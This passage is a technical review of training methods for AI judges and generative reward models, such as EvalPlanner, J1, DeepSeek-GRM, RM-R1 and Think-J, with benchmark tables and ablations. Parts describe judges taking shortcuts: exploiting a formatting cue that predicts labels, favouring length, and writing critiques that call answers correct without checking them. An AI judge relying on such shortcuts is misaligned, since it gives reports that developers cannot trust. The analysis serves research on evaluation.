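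Results for a smaller model are mixed as well. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 69.5% to 83.0% on RewardBench, close to the untrained 70B model. But *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained 8B judge scored slightly below the untrained 8B model on PPE (54.1% against 55.5%) and on JudgeBench (30.2% against 32.3%). The trained judge was more consistent, as swapping the order of the responses reversed 25.7% of its verdicts on the PPE correctness pairs, against 44.1% for the untrained model.

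Other judges soon scored higher than EvalPlanner on several benchmarks. Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train J1 on the same synthetic pairs. At 70B, J1 reached 69.3% on FollowBenchEval and 60.0% on JudgeBench, though it scored half a point below EvalPlanner on RewardBench. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, reached 71.7% on FollowBenchEval and 68.9% on JudgeBench. It also beat EvalPlanner on RM-Bench but scored about three points lower on RewardBench, at 90.6%.

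### What each part of the training adds

To find out which parts of the method matter, Saha and colleagues trained several versions from Llama-3.1-70B on 2,500 MATH instructions and tested them on RewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed model, no training | 84.0% |
| Trained to give the verdict only | 86.2% |
| Plans limited to a list of criteria | 83.9% |
| Plans limited to verification questions | 84.8% |
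| Free-form plans, fine-tuning only | 86.8% |
| Free-form plans, fine-tuning and DPO | 90.5% |

Fine-tuning on plans and executions did only 0.6 points better than training on bare verdicts. DPO then added 3.7 points, even though the plan cancels out of the DPO loss if the training pairs follow the published formula. The ablation suggests that much of EvalPlanner's improvement came from better execution. It doesn't prove this, because DPO also introduced the incorrect evaluations and many more examples per instruction, and because the plans may have improved indirectly.

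The form of the plan mattered more than having one. Lists of criteria left the judge no better than the seed, and both restricted forms did worse than training on the verdict alone. (Free-form plans scored 86.8%, the same as the fine-tuned version without DPO, so the comparison of forms apparently used fine-tuning only.) Saha and colleagues credit the greater detail of free-form plans, but these plans may have done better because they included the answer. All the training instructions were mathematics problems, and the free-form prompt invites a reference answer, so many of the plans probably contained a worked solution, as the published geometry plan does. A list of criteria or questions would usually lack one. Zheng and colleagues had already found that a reference solution sharply reduced a judge's errors in mathematics. If the solutions explain the advantage, the result is little guide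 to judging essays or advice.

Training on WildChat instead of MATH raised accuracy on harder chat from 79.8% to 82.9% but lowered it on reasoning from 93.4% to 89.3%. The full system trains on both.

Saha and colleagues also varied how many plans and executions they sampled for each instruction. The possible pairs column was calculated for this report, assuming that executions divide evenly between the two orders.

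| Plans | Executions per plan | Most DPO pairs possible per instruction | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 90.5% |

Adding plans raised the score by half a point, and doubling the executions raised it by another 1.2. Extra executions should help if DPO learns mainly from differences between them. But they also increase the number of training pairs much faster than extra plans do, and the experiment didn't hold that number constant, so it can't show whether diversity among the plans is valuable in itself.

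The second round of DPO raised the score more than extra data did. One round on 5,000 pairs of responses gave 92.3%, one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5%, and two rounds on the 22,000 gave 93.9%. Saha and colleagues attribute the difference to fresh evaluations from an improved judge. But the plans also changed between rounds. In the first round, the seed model writes every plan without seeing the responses, while in the second, the judge writes them after seeing both responses, as it will in use. Either change could account for the 1.4-point gain. To separate their effects, one could run the second round with the improved judge writing its plans from the instruction alone.

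### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments isolates the value of writing a plan. That would require comparing EvalPlanner with a judge that reasons freely about the responses without first writing a plan. Both would need the same seed, response pairs, number of sampled evaluations and rounds of DPO. The verdict-only version lacks the plan, the reasoning and DPO, so its 4.3-point deficit against the full method can't be attributed to the plan alone. The Self-Taught Evaluators judge did write out its reasoning, and scored 90.0% on RewardBench against EvalPlanner's 93.9%, but it was also trained without DPO.

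Whitehouse and colleagues made the closest comparison, using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They trained one 8B judge with a prompt that asked it to plan and then execute, and another with a prompt that only asked it to think. Across six sets of test results, the two differed by at most 2.3 points, and each scored higher on three. The judge without the planning prompt still tended to write criteria and reference answers without being asked, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of requiring a plan rather than the effect of planning itself.

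Planning may have other benefits that overall accuracy doesn't measure. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (2026) uses a prompt called PlanJudge to make models plan and then execute in the same way, without extra training. It reports that this significantly reduces the biases of reasoning models, which otherwise tend to favour responses for superficial qualities.

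## Self-principled critique tuning, which learns principles by reinforcement learning

Liu, Wang and colleagues, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, introduced self-principled critique tuning (SPCT) in April 2025, together with a family of judges called DeepSeek-GRM. Each judgment in an SPCT training group has its own principles, and the reward or penalty for the verdict also applies to those principles. Training therefore compares different sets of principles, whereas EvalPlanner's published loss trains a judge to carry out a plan without comparing one plan with another.

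### Principles filtered by the right answer

Before training a judge, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether principles improve the verdicts of existing models. GPT-4o made four attempts at judging each pair of responses in the harder chat part of RewardBench, writing principles and scoring both responses each time. They kept the principles from the attempts that scored the better response higher, then gave these filtered principles to GPT-4o and to a smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. Each model also judged without principles and with its own unfiltered principles.

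| Principles | GPT-4o | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 59.1% |
| The judge's own, unfiltered | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o did not improve with its own principles but improved by 1.7 points with the filtered ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues concluded that good principles improve verdicts and that a model needs training to write them reliably.

However, the filter uses the label of the same pair that the judge then has to decide. Suppose GPT-4o writes "the answer should be concise" in two of its attempts and "the answer should be thorough" in the other two. The filter will tend to keep the principle about concision if the shorter response is better, and the one about thoroughness if the longer response is better. Both principles are reasonable, but choosing between them this way gives the judge information about which response is better. Principles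 can't be filtered this way when the judge is in use, because the label is unknown.

The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o sometimes writes principles that lead to better verdicts, but not that it could identify them without the label or that they would help with other pairs. Some may have been kept only because the judge guessed right while using them.

Even with this help, GPT-4o got only about eight more of the 456 pairs right. Its remaining errors may come from applying principles badly, or from pairs where all four attempts failed, so there were no principles to keep. Gemma gained more, but its own unfiltered principles had already added 4.9 points. The filtered principles added four more, perhaps partly because GPT-4o, the stronger model, wrote them. On a second set of pairs, which tests instruction following, both kinds of principles changed each model's accuracy by less than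 two points.

### Principles, critique and scores in one output

DeepSeek-GRM is a pointwise generative reward model. It reads the instruction x and all n responses, writes a set of principles p, writes a critique C that applies them, and ends with a score for each response:

$$p \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n), \qquad C \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n, p), \qquad (S_1,\dots,S_n) = f(C)$$

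Here π_θ is the judge, y₁ to y_n are the responses, and f is a simple program that reads the scores from the end of the critique. Each score S_i is a whole number from 1 to 10. π_θ appears twice because one model writes both the principles and the critique in a single output.

DeepSeek-GRM can score one, two or ten responses with the same prompt, so its developers could train it on datasets that had previously needed different formats.

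The judge starts with some general criteria from its prompt, such as following instructions, usefulness and level of detail. As prompted, it adds criteria specific to the request and gives them weights, then chooses an overall score for each response. Unlike in OpenRS, no program multiplies the weights by separate marks, so a principle weighted at 40% need not account for 40% of the score.

### Rejective fine-tuning and hinted sampling

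The first training stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the judge to write principles and critiques in the right format. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of responses three times. If response j is the best according to the label, a judgment counts as correct when

$$S_j > S_i \quad \text{for every } i \neq j$$

For a single response, the score has to equal the label.

Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped every incorrect judgment. They also dropped questions that the model judged correctly all three times, because these were too easy to be useful. The first rule would leave out the hardest questions, which the model judged incorrectly all three times.

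The researchers used hinted sampling to recover some of them. In the prompt, they identified the best response by its position, then sampled one judgment and kept it if its scores agreed with the hint. Hinted and unhinted sampling together produced 186,000 judgments. For fine-tuning, the researchers mixed these with 1.07 million ordinary instruction-following examples.

Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes took shortcuts when writing hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and the two responses give 408 and 398. A judge without a hint has to do the multiplication. A judge that has been told the first response is better can write "Response 1 calculates correctly, while Response 2 makes an arithmetic error" without checking either. The filter accepts this critique because it checks only the scores. Fine-tuning then teaches the judge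 to declare an answer correct without working it out, even though in use it has no hint about which response is better.

Later methods tell the judge more than which response won. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model reads the request and both responses and lists one to five points that a good critique should address. A second model checks how each critique handles these points, without seeing which response the critique chose. If all eight judgments of a pair pick the wrong response, the judge gets one of them back with the findings and revises it. A finding such as "the critique overlooks the word limit" gives the judge something specific to check, so it doesn't have to work out from the winner alone why its judgment was wrong. The findings can still be wrong, because the model that lists the points does not see the correct verdict.

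In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge proposes its own rubric and gives a verdict. The same model, acting as a teacher, then evaluates the pair of responses again with a rubric written by experts, which labels each criterion with the response it favours. These labels can reveal the winner almost as clearly as a hint does. But the prompt requires the teacher to check each criterion against the responses before adding up the criteria, which makes an unsupported verdict less likely.

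### Reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 or −1

DeepSeek-GRM's second stage uses GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge now writes its own judgments, without hints, and gets a reward of +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for any other. Take a request with three responses, of which the second is the best. The table gives four constructed judgments, each with its own principles and critique:

| Judgment | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Reward |
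|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 5 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 2 | −1 |

A and B get the same reward although they disagree about whether the first response is better than the third. C gets the same penalty for a tie as D gets for preferring the wrong response. The reward doesn't depend on the size of the lead or the general level of the scores, so 2, 3 and 1 would earn as much as 9, 10 and 8. With several responses, the reward therefore teaches the judge to find the best one, but not what a score of 8 should mean. This does little harm when the judge compares responses in one prompt, but scores from separate prompts are harder to compare because the same response may get an 8 beside weak rivals and a 6 beside strong ones.

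The average reward in this group is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so GRPO gives A and B a credit of +1 and C and D a credit of −1. It applies this credit to every token in the judgment, including the principles. A, B, C and D can each have different principles, whereas the evaluations in an EvalPlanner training pair share a plan. Training makes the principles in A and B more likely and those in C and D less likely.

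Over many samples, this favours principles that lead to correct verdicts more often. If a set of principles leads to the right verdict with probability a, and the judge's average success rate on that question is ā, its expected credit before the division by the standard deviation is

$$(2a - 1) - (2\bar{a} - 1) = 2(a - \bar{a})$$

Suppose the judge is equally likely to write either of two sets of principles, one with a success rate of 80% and the other with 50%. The average is 65%, so the better set has an expected credit of +0.3 and the other −0.3.

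Any single update is much noisier than this average. The judge applies each set of principles only once, so the weaker set gets a reward of +1 half the time and the better set gets −1 one time in five. EvalPlanner executes each plan eight times, which gives a much better estimate of the plan's success rate. One could combine the two designs by sampling several critiques for each set of principles and rewarding the set with their average result, but this would take several times as much computation.

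The reward measures only whether the principles lead to the labelled verdict. If the longer response is usually better in the training data, a principle that favours length will be rewarded even where length is irrelevant. The judge may also have chosen a response before writing any principles.

### A stronger KL penalty

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 earned a separate reward for keeping to the required format. SPCT has no such reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead strengthened the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Leaving out some details of GRPO, training maximizes

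$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where r̂ is the reward of +1 or −1, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The judge has already learned the format by fine-tuning, so staying close to the fine-tuned model preserves it.

The penalty also limits biases. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried several values of β and chose the largest, 0.08. With lower values, the judge's accuracy collapsed on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat in RewardBench, and it became biased towards other kinds of task. But the penalty applies to content as well as format, so it also keeps the principles close to those the judge learned from DeepSeek-V2.5, which may limit how far reinforcement learning can improve them.

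### Results from a single judgment

The main version, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, starts from Gemma-2-27B. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained several other kinds of judge and reward model from the same base, using as much of the same data as each format allowed. They averaged four scores: one on RewardBench, one each on PPE's human preferences and correctness pairs, and one on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. Some RMB items are lists of responses, and the judge has to score the best one above all the others. Each result below comes from one judgment per test item.

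| Model | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Hybrid (critique, then a number) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, both stages | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

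DeepSeek-GRM did better than the plain judge on all four benchmarks, though by only half a point on human preferences and one point on correctness. Most of its overall 2.1-point advantage comes from RMB and RewardBench.

DeepSeek-GRM's 1.3-point average lead over the scalar model is less secure. It scored 11.1 points higher on RMB and 4.3 higher on RewardBench, but 6.9 lower on correctness and 3.6 lower on human preferences. Without RMB, the scalar model would lead by about two points on average. The scalar model's better result on human preferences weakens the case for SPCT, because open-ended requests are the main reason for writing criteria case by case. DeepSeek-GRM's results are more even across the four tests, which matters if one judge has to handle every kind of request.

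Some larger models did better without SPCT. GPT-4o averaged 71.3 on the same four scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a RewardBench score of 87.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters. That is one point higher than DeepSeek-GRM-27B's score. The advantage of SPCT is clearest when the models compared are the same size.

*ReasonGRM* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 94.1% on RewardBench's ordinary chat category, 78.3% on harder chat, 88.0% on safety and 83.8% on reasoning. The harder chat score is well above the 68.0% that an untrained Gemma reached with GPT-4o's filtered principles, so training on preference data helped the judge more than giving it good principles did. The reasoning score is well below the 96.1% of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model of the same size, which is consistent with DeepSeek-GRM's weak result on PPE correctness.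 On RMB, DeepSeek-GRM picked the better response in 80.5% of helpfulness pairs but found the best response in only 62.3% of helpfulness lists.

*ReasonGRM* gives the same overall results as Liu, Wang and colleagues (86.0 on RewardBench and 69.0 on RMB). It probably copied them, so they are not an independent confirmation.

### What each part of SPCT adds

Liu, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and compared the average scores:

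| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 69.9 |
| Both stages, without principles | 67.5 |
| Both stages, without the sampled judgments in fine-tuning | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning only, without hinted judgments | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning only, without unhinted judgments | 67.4 |
| Fine-tuning only, without either | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning only, without general instruction data | 63.3 |

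Without the principles, the judge scored 2.4 points lower, slightly below the plain judge. This is more direct evidence that written criteria help than any of EvalPlanner's ablations, because the training otherwise has the same two stages. But neither this paper nor EvalPlanner compares its judge with a version that writes a similar amount of free reasoning instead.

The two training stages partly substitute for each other. Reinforcement learning raised the average by 2.6 points, from 66.1 to 68.7, when fine-tuning had included no sampled judgments, but by only 1.1 points when it had. A judge can therefore learn much of what it would learn from sampled judgments by making its own attempts and being rewarded for correct verdicts. It still needs general instruction data, without which the fine-tuned judge lost 5.5 points, more than twice what the finished judge lost without principles.

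Although hinted judgments contain shortcuts, adding them to the unhinted ones raised the fine-tuned judge's score from 68.0 to 68.8. The unhinted judgments mattered more, and Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts are the reason. However, the two kinds also cover different questions, because only hinted sampling can supply examples for questions that the model otherwise always gets wrong. Many of the differences in the table are around one point, so a second training run could change the ranking.

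### Cost, checkable tasks and labels

In an appendix, Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM is much slower than a scalar model of the same size, which makes it hard to use in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM has to write principles and a critique, token by token, before it reaches its scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) tries to save time with a single model that can switch between quick scoring and written reasoning, so that it doesn't have to reason at length about every response.

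In the appendix, Liu, Wang and colleagues also concede that scalar models remain better on tasks with checkable answers. They suggest that a scalar model may detect hidden features of correct reasoning, while a generative judge must be good enough at reasoning to work through the problem in words. They found that a reference answer or longer reasoning reduced the gap, but reference answers are often unavailable and longer reasoning makes the judge even slower. They propose giving future judges code interpreters and search engines, so that a judge could run a program or look up a fact instead of relying on its own critique.

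SPCT also depends on labels that identify the best response, and it uses them in both stages. *ConsistRM* (2026) credits DeepSeek-GRM with inspiring later work on generative judges, but criticizes these judges for relying on labelled data and training in several stages. It instead trains a judge on the consistency of its own outputs. This avoids labelling, but consistency alone cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *ReflectRM* (2026) has the judge reflect on its own analyses to find the reliable ones.

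### Rubrics in DeepSeek's later models

Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest writing and storing principles in advance, so that a separate step can produce the critiques. DeepSeek's later models use something similar. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes GRPO training in which programs check the results of reasoning and agent tasks, while a generative reward model judges general tasks using rubrics specific to each prompt. For search agents, the developers prepared detailed rubrics covering several aspects of quality, and a generative reward model scored the responses against them.

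An SPCT judge, by contrast, writes new principles for each set of responses. The description of V3.2's general tasks does not specify whether a person or a model writes the rubrics, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek used SPCT to train the judge.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also has a generative reward model and rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify, but cautions that companies often document such practices only partially. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a personal blog post, adds that the model being trained judges its own responses to these tasks, without a separate judge, and that training improves its writing and judging together. Before SPCT, DeepSeek had already used DeepSeek-V3 to give feedback on that model's own answers to open-ended questions. Self-judging removes the need for a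 second model, but a model may miss an error in its own answer for the same reason that it made the error.

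## Reasoning judges rewarded only for the verdict

EvalPlanner and DeepSeek-GRM both learn from examples in which a judge writes a plan or principles first. Outcome-only training, which rewards the right verdict regardless of the text that led to it, might make such examples unnecessary. If writing criteria helps a judge reach the right verdict, reinforcement learning should make the judge write them more often, even if nobody asked for them. Four judges from 2025 are relevant here. RM-R1 must write a rubric for some requests, J1 can reason in any order, JudgeLRM uses four fixed criteria, and Think-J learns from short explanations.

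### RM-R1: a rubric for chat, a solution for reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, built a pairwise judge that treats open-ended and checkable requests differently. Its prompt, which they call chain-of-rubrics, sets out four steps:

1. The judge reads the request and both responses, and labels the task as chat or reasoning. Chat includes safety questions and rewriting, while reasoning includes mathematics, coding and anything that takes several steps of inference.
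2. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with weights and justifies its choices. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself.
3. It compares the responses against the rubric or the solution, quoting or summarizing them as it goes.
4. It names the better response.

The chat rubrics are closer to principles than to checklists. A typical one gives accuracy 40% and clarity 20%. They are also informed criteria.

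Training starts with distillation, in which a model learns from text written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluated just under 9,000 pairs and got about a quarter wrong, mostly in the harder chat examples. Chen and colleagues gave each failed evaluation to OpenAI's o3 together with the right answer, and o3 wrote a corrected version. The hinted judgments in SPCT also come from a model that was given the right answer.

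The fine-tuned judge is then trained with GRPO on 64,000 pairs. It writes seven judgments of each pair and gets +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one, with no reward for the rubric or the solution. A judge trained this way will use any clue that predicts the label. Chen and colleagues found such a clue in one of their datasets, where every rejected response from one source contained a chat-formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. They removed that source, which made up about 30% of the dataset.

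Three of the six versions of RM-R1 start from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. The other three start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on the long reasoning of its R1 model. These three skip the distillation stage and are prompted only for a verdict, with no mention of rubrics or task types.

### What the rubric step adds

Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to Qwen-2.5-32B and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

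| Version | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no rubric | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With a rubric for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With chat and reasoning separated | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

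The judge without a rubric still reasons in writing, because its prompt tells it to compare the responses before giving a verdict. The second and third rows therefore come close to comparing prescribed criteria with free reasoning under the same kind of training, which EvalPlanner's ablations do not do. The rubric added 0.6 points on average. It helped most on safety and harder chat, by about one point each (about five of the 456 pairs in harder chat), and did not improve the reasoning score.

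Reinforcement learning without a rubric had already added 3.7 points, about two thirds of the total improvement. Separating the two kinds of task, so that the judge solved reasoning problems instead of writing rubrics for them, raised the reasoning score by 2.1 points. For questions with a checkable answer, attempting a solution seems to help the judge more than listing the qualities of a good answer.

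RewardBench may not be sensitive enough to show the effect of a rubric. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on all the training data to give only a verdict, with no written reasoning. This model scored 90.9% on RewardBench, half a point below RM-R1, but on RMB it scored 65.9% and RM-R1 scored 73.0%. If written reasoning barely changes the RewardBench score, a benefit from rubrics could easily go undetected there. The rubric ablation has no RMB results.

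The versions built on DeepSeek's reasoning models were not told to write rubrics. At 32B, they averaged 81.5% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, against 81.2% for the Qwen version with rubrics. The DeepSeek-based judge led by 91.8% to 80.2% on RM-Bench mathematics, but trailed by 2.8 points on RewardBench's harder chat and by 3.2 on RMB. This fits the idea that rubrics help with open-ended requests. But the prompt may explain little of the difference, because only the Qwen version learned from evaluations by Claude and o3, and DeepSeek had trained the other model on 800,000 reasoning examples.

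Chen and colleagues also varied the DeepSeek-based 14B judge's output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, using the same limit in training and testing. Accuracy rose with the limit. Longer reasoning can therefore help without prescribed criteria, although some of the gain may come from fewer judgments reaching the limit before they are complete.

In one published example of how distillation changes the rubrics, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A gives a bare list of eleven, and Chatbot B gives seven with explanations. A 14B judge trained without distillation put relevance first in its rubric, left out accuracy and chose A. With distillation, the judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose B, the preferred response. Its rubric was better suited to a medical question, but the judge applied it badly. It faulted A for listing vision loss, which is a known complication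 of the disease, and accepted B's claim about dark patches on the hands and feet without comment. The reward is still +1 because the verdict is correct. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* found that outcome-only training can improve verdicts while making the findings on individual criteria less accurate.

### J1: the same pairs as EvalPlanner, without a fixed plan

Whitehouse and colleagues work at Meta, and four of them also worked on EvalPlanner. They trained J1 on EvalPlanner's 22,000 synthetic pairs, but used GRPO instead of fine-tuning and DPO. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both orders of each pair go in the same training batch.

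J1's reasoning typically includes criteria, a reference answer, a second check of whether the responses are correct, and a comparison. Its length settles at around 500 tokens. The default "thinking" prompt asks for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, so these elements are not spontaneous. The prompt leaves their order and format open, whereas the alternative prompt, modelled on EvalPlanner, requires a marked plan followed by its execution. Comparing the two prompts therefore shows what a fixed plan adds when the judge already has to state its criteria.

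The table compares both 8B versions with EvalPlanner and the untrained model. The last column shows a third version of J1, which used the thinking prompt and was also penalized for wrong verdicts.

| Test | Untrained | EvalPlanner | J1, planning prompt | J1, thinking prompt | J1, thinking prompt with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human preferences | 56.4 | 55.5 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| PPE correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 59.2 | 59.1 |
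| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

EvalPlanner and the J1 version with the planning prompt both write a plan and carry it out, and both were trained on the same pairs. J1 scored 2.8 to 14.1 points higher on all six tests, while changing its prompt changed its scores by at most 2.3 points. At this size, the training method mattered far more than the plan. Whitehouse and colleagues did not repeat the prompt comparison at 70B, where J1 leads EvalPlanner by at most 3.9 points.

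The version with the penalty gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance. In the basic form of GRPO, a penalty for wrong verdicts should change nothing, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any shift or stretch of the rewards. Suppose six of eight judgments are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the credits are

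$$\frac{1-0.75}{0.433}\approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{0-0.75}{0.433}\approx -1.73$$

These are the same credits as in the earlier GRPO example, which used rewards of 1 and −1. Yet the two versions of J1 differ by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, 2.9 on JudgeBench and 2.6 on RM-Bench. Whitehouse and colleagues interpret the lower scores as slight harm from the penalty. If they used the basic form of GRPO and every judgment earned one of two rewards, these differences are training noise, and the planning prompt's gains on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are no larger than that noise. In that case, the clearest difference between the prompts is on human preferences, where the looser prompt scores 1.2 points higher and the two thinking versions are only 0.3 apart.

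Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only when it picked the right response in both presentation orders. On the PPE correctness pairs, the 8B judge's position-consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 points. An outcome reward can thus correct a particular bias without any instruction about criteria, if the bias affects the verdict.

A pointwise version of J1 reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. In training, it is rewarded if the better response of a pair gets the higher score. It is prompted for criteria and a description of an ideal answer, but it cannot choose criteria that favour one response over the other because it never sees both. On the PPE correctness pairs, the 8B pointwise version ranked 53.8% correctly, against 43.9% position-consistent accuracy for the best pairwise version. The pointwise version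 gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of pairs.

### JudgeLRM and Think-J: reasoning without self-written rubrics

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5 models to reason freely and then score two responses. The prompt names the same four criteria for every request: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The reward is mainly for ranking the responses correctly, with smaller amounts for matching GPT-4's score labels, leaving a clear margin between the two scores and using the right format.

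On PandaLM, a test set with human labels, the 7B judge agreed with the labels in 78.3% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the same model fine-tuned on the same training set. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a judge that has fixed criteria. How much of the gain comes from reasoning is less clear, because in the published example the fine-tuned judge gives its scores first and explains them afterwards. JudgeLRM's advantage in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, grew with the share of requests that need reasoning to judge. It was zero for office software, where 7% of requests need reasoning, and 4.5 points for entertainment and media, where 29% do. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only five categories of request.

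In one published example, JudgeLRM compares two sets of study notes on US history, one vague and repetitive and the other a list of dated events. It criticizes the vague notes and praises the list, then writes that what matters for this task is identifying key events, dates and changes. Nobody had asked it for a criterion specific to the request, so a judge can evidently produce one by itself. But JudgeLRM stated this criterion after finding the list better, so the criterion may have summed up its preference rather than guided it.

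JudgeLRM also reports a small test of a bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. The bonus left agreement unchanged and lowered F1 from 75.1 to 71.3. Because 120 tokens is only a paragraph, the bonus just discouraged very short judgments, and the result is weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Think-J* that judging may not need long reasoning, because spotting one key factor is enough in most cases. They had DeepSeek-R1 judge 707 carefully chosen pairs and kept only its closing explanations, without the long reasoning that came before. They fine-tuned a model on these explanations, then trained it on a larger set of preference pairs with either GRPO or DPO. For DPO, they added a critic that reads a verdict and then writes reasoning to fit it. When the judge is right, the critic argues for the wrong verdict to supply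 the rejected text. When the judge is wrong, the critic argues for the right verdict to supply the chosen text, which is post-hoc rationalization by design.

Huang and colleagues compared training methods on two base models and two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Training | Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen-2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen-2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
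|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| None, with reasoning | 58.8 | 58.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts | 72.2 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and verdicts | 72.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Think-J | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

Written reasoning did not reliably help untrained judges. It lowered Llama's score by ten points and made no difference to Qwen's. Even after fine-tuning, its effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 20.2, and the large gain arose because fine-tuning on verdicts alone had left Llama close to chance. Think-J beat fine-tuning on reasoning in every column, by 2.3 to 9.3 points, but its lead is somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues report whichever of their two methods scored better. The table is evidence about reasoning and training but not about rubrics, because none of these rows varies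 whether the judge writes criteria.

### Criteria or reasoning

These results could mean that stating criteria helps the judge, because it has to decide what matters before it is drawn to one response. They could also mean that the judge improves because it reasons at greater length and is rewarded for correct verdicts, and that writing a rubric is just one of several ways to use that length.

Reinforcement learning clearly accounts for most of the measured gains, both in RM-R1's ablation and in J1's lead over EvalPlanner, but it may work partly by improving the criteria. The J1 judge with the thinking prompt also states criteria, and these may have improved during training. The experiments measure only the effect of telling a judge to use a certain format. That effect is small for RM-R1's rubrics, at 0.6 points, and J1's plan has no consistent effect. DeepSeek-GRM lost 2.4 points when its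 developers removed the principles from both training stages, though the judge may also have written less without them.

There is good evidence that reasoning can help without training in judging. Whitehouse and colleagues tested an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's general reasoning. It scored 69.3% on RM-Bench, 15 points above the ordinary model and slightly above EvalPlanner. But it did no better than the ordinary model on JudgeBench, so longer reasoning is not a full explanation either.

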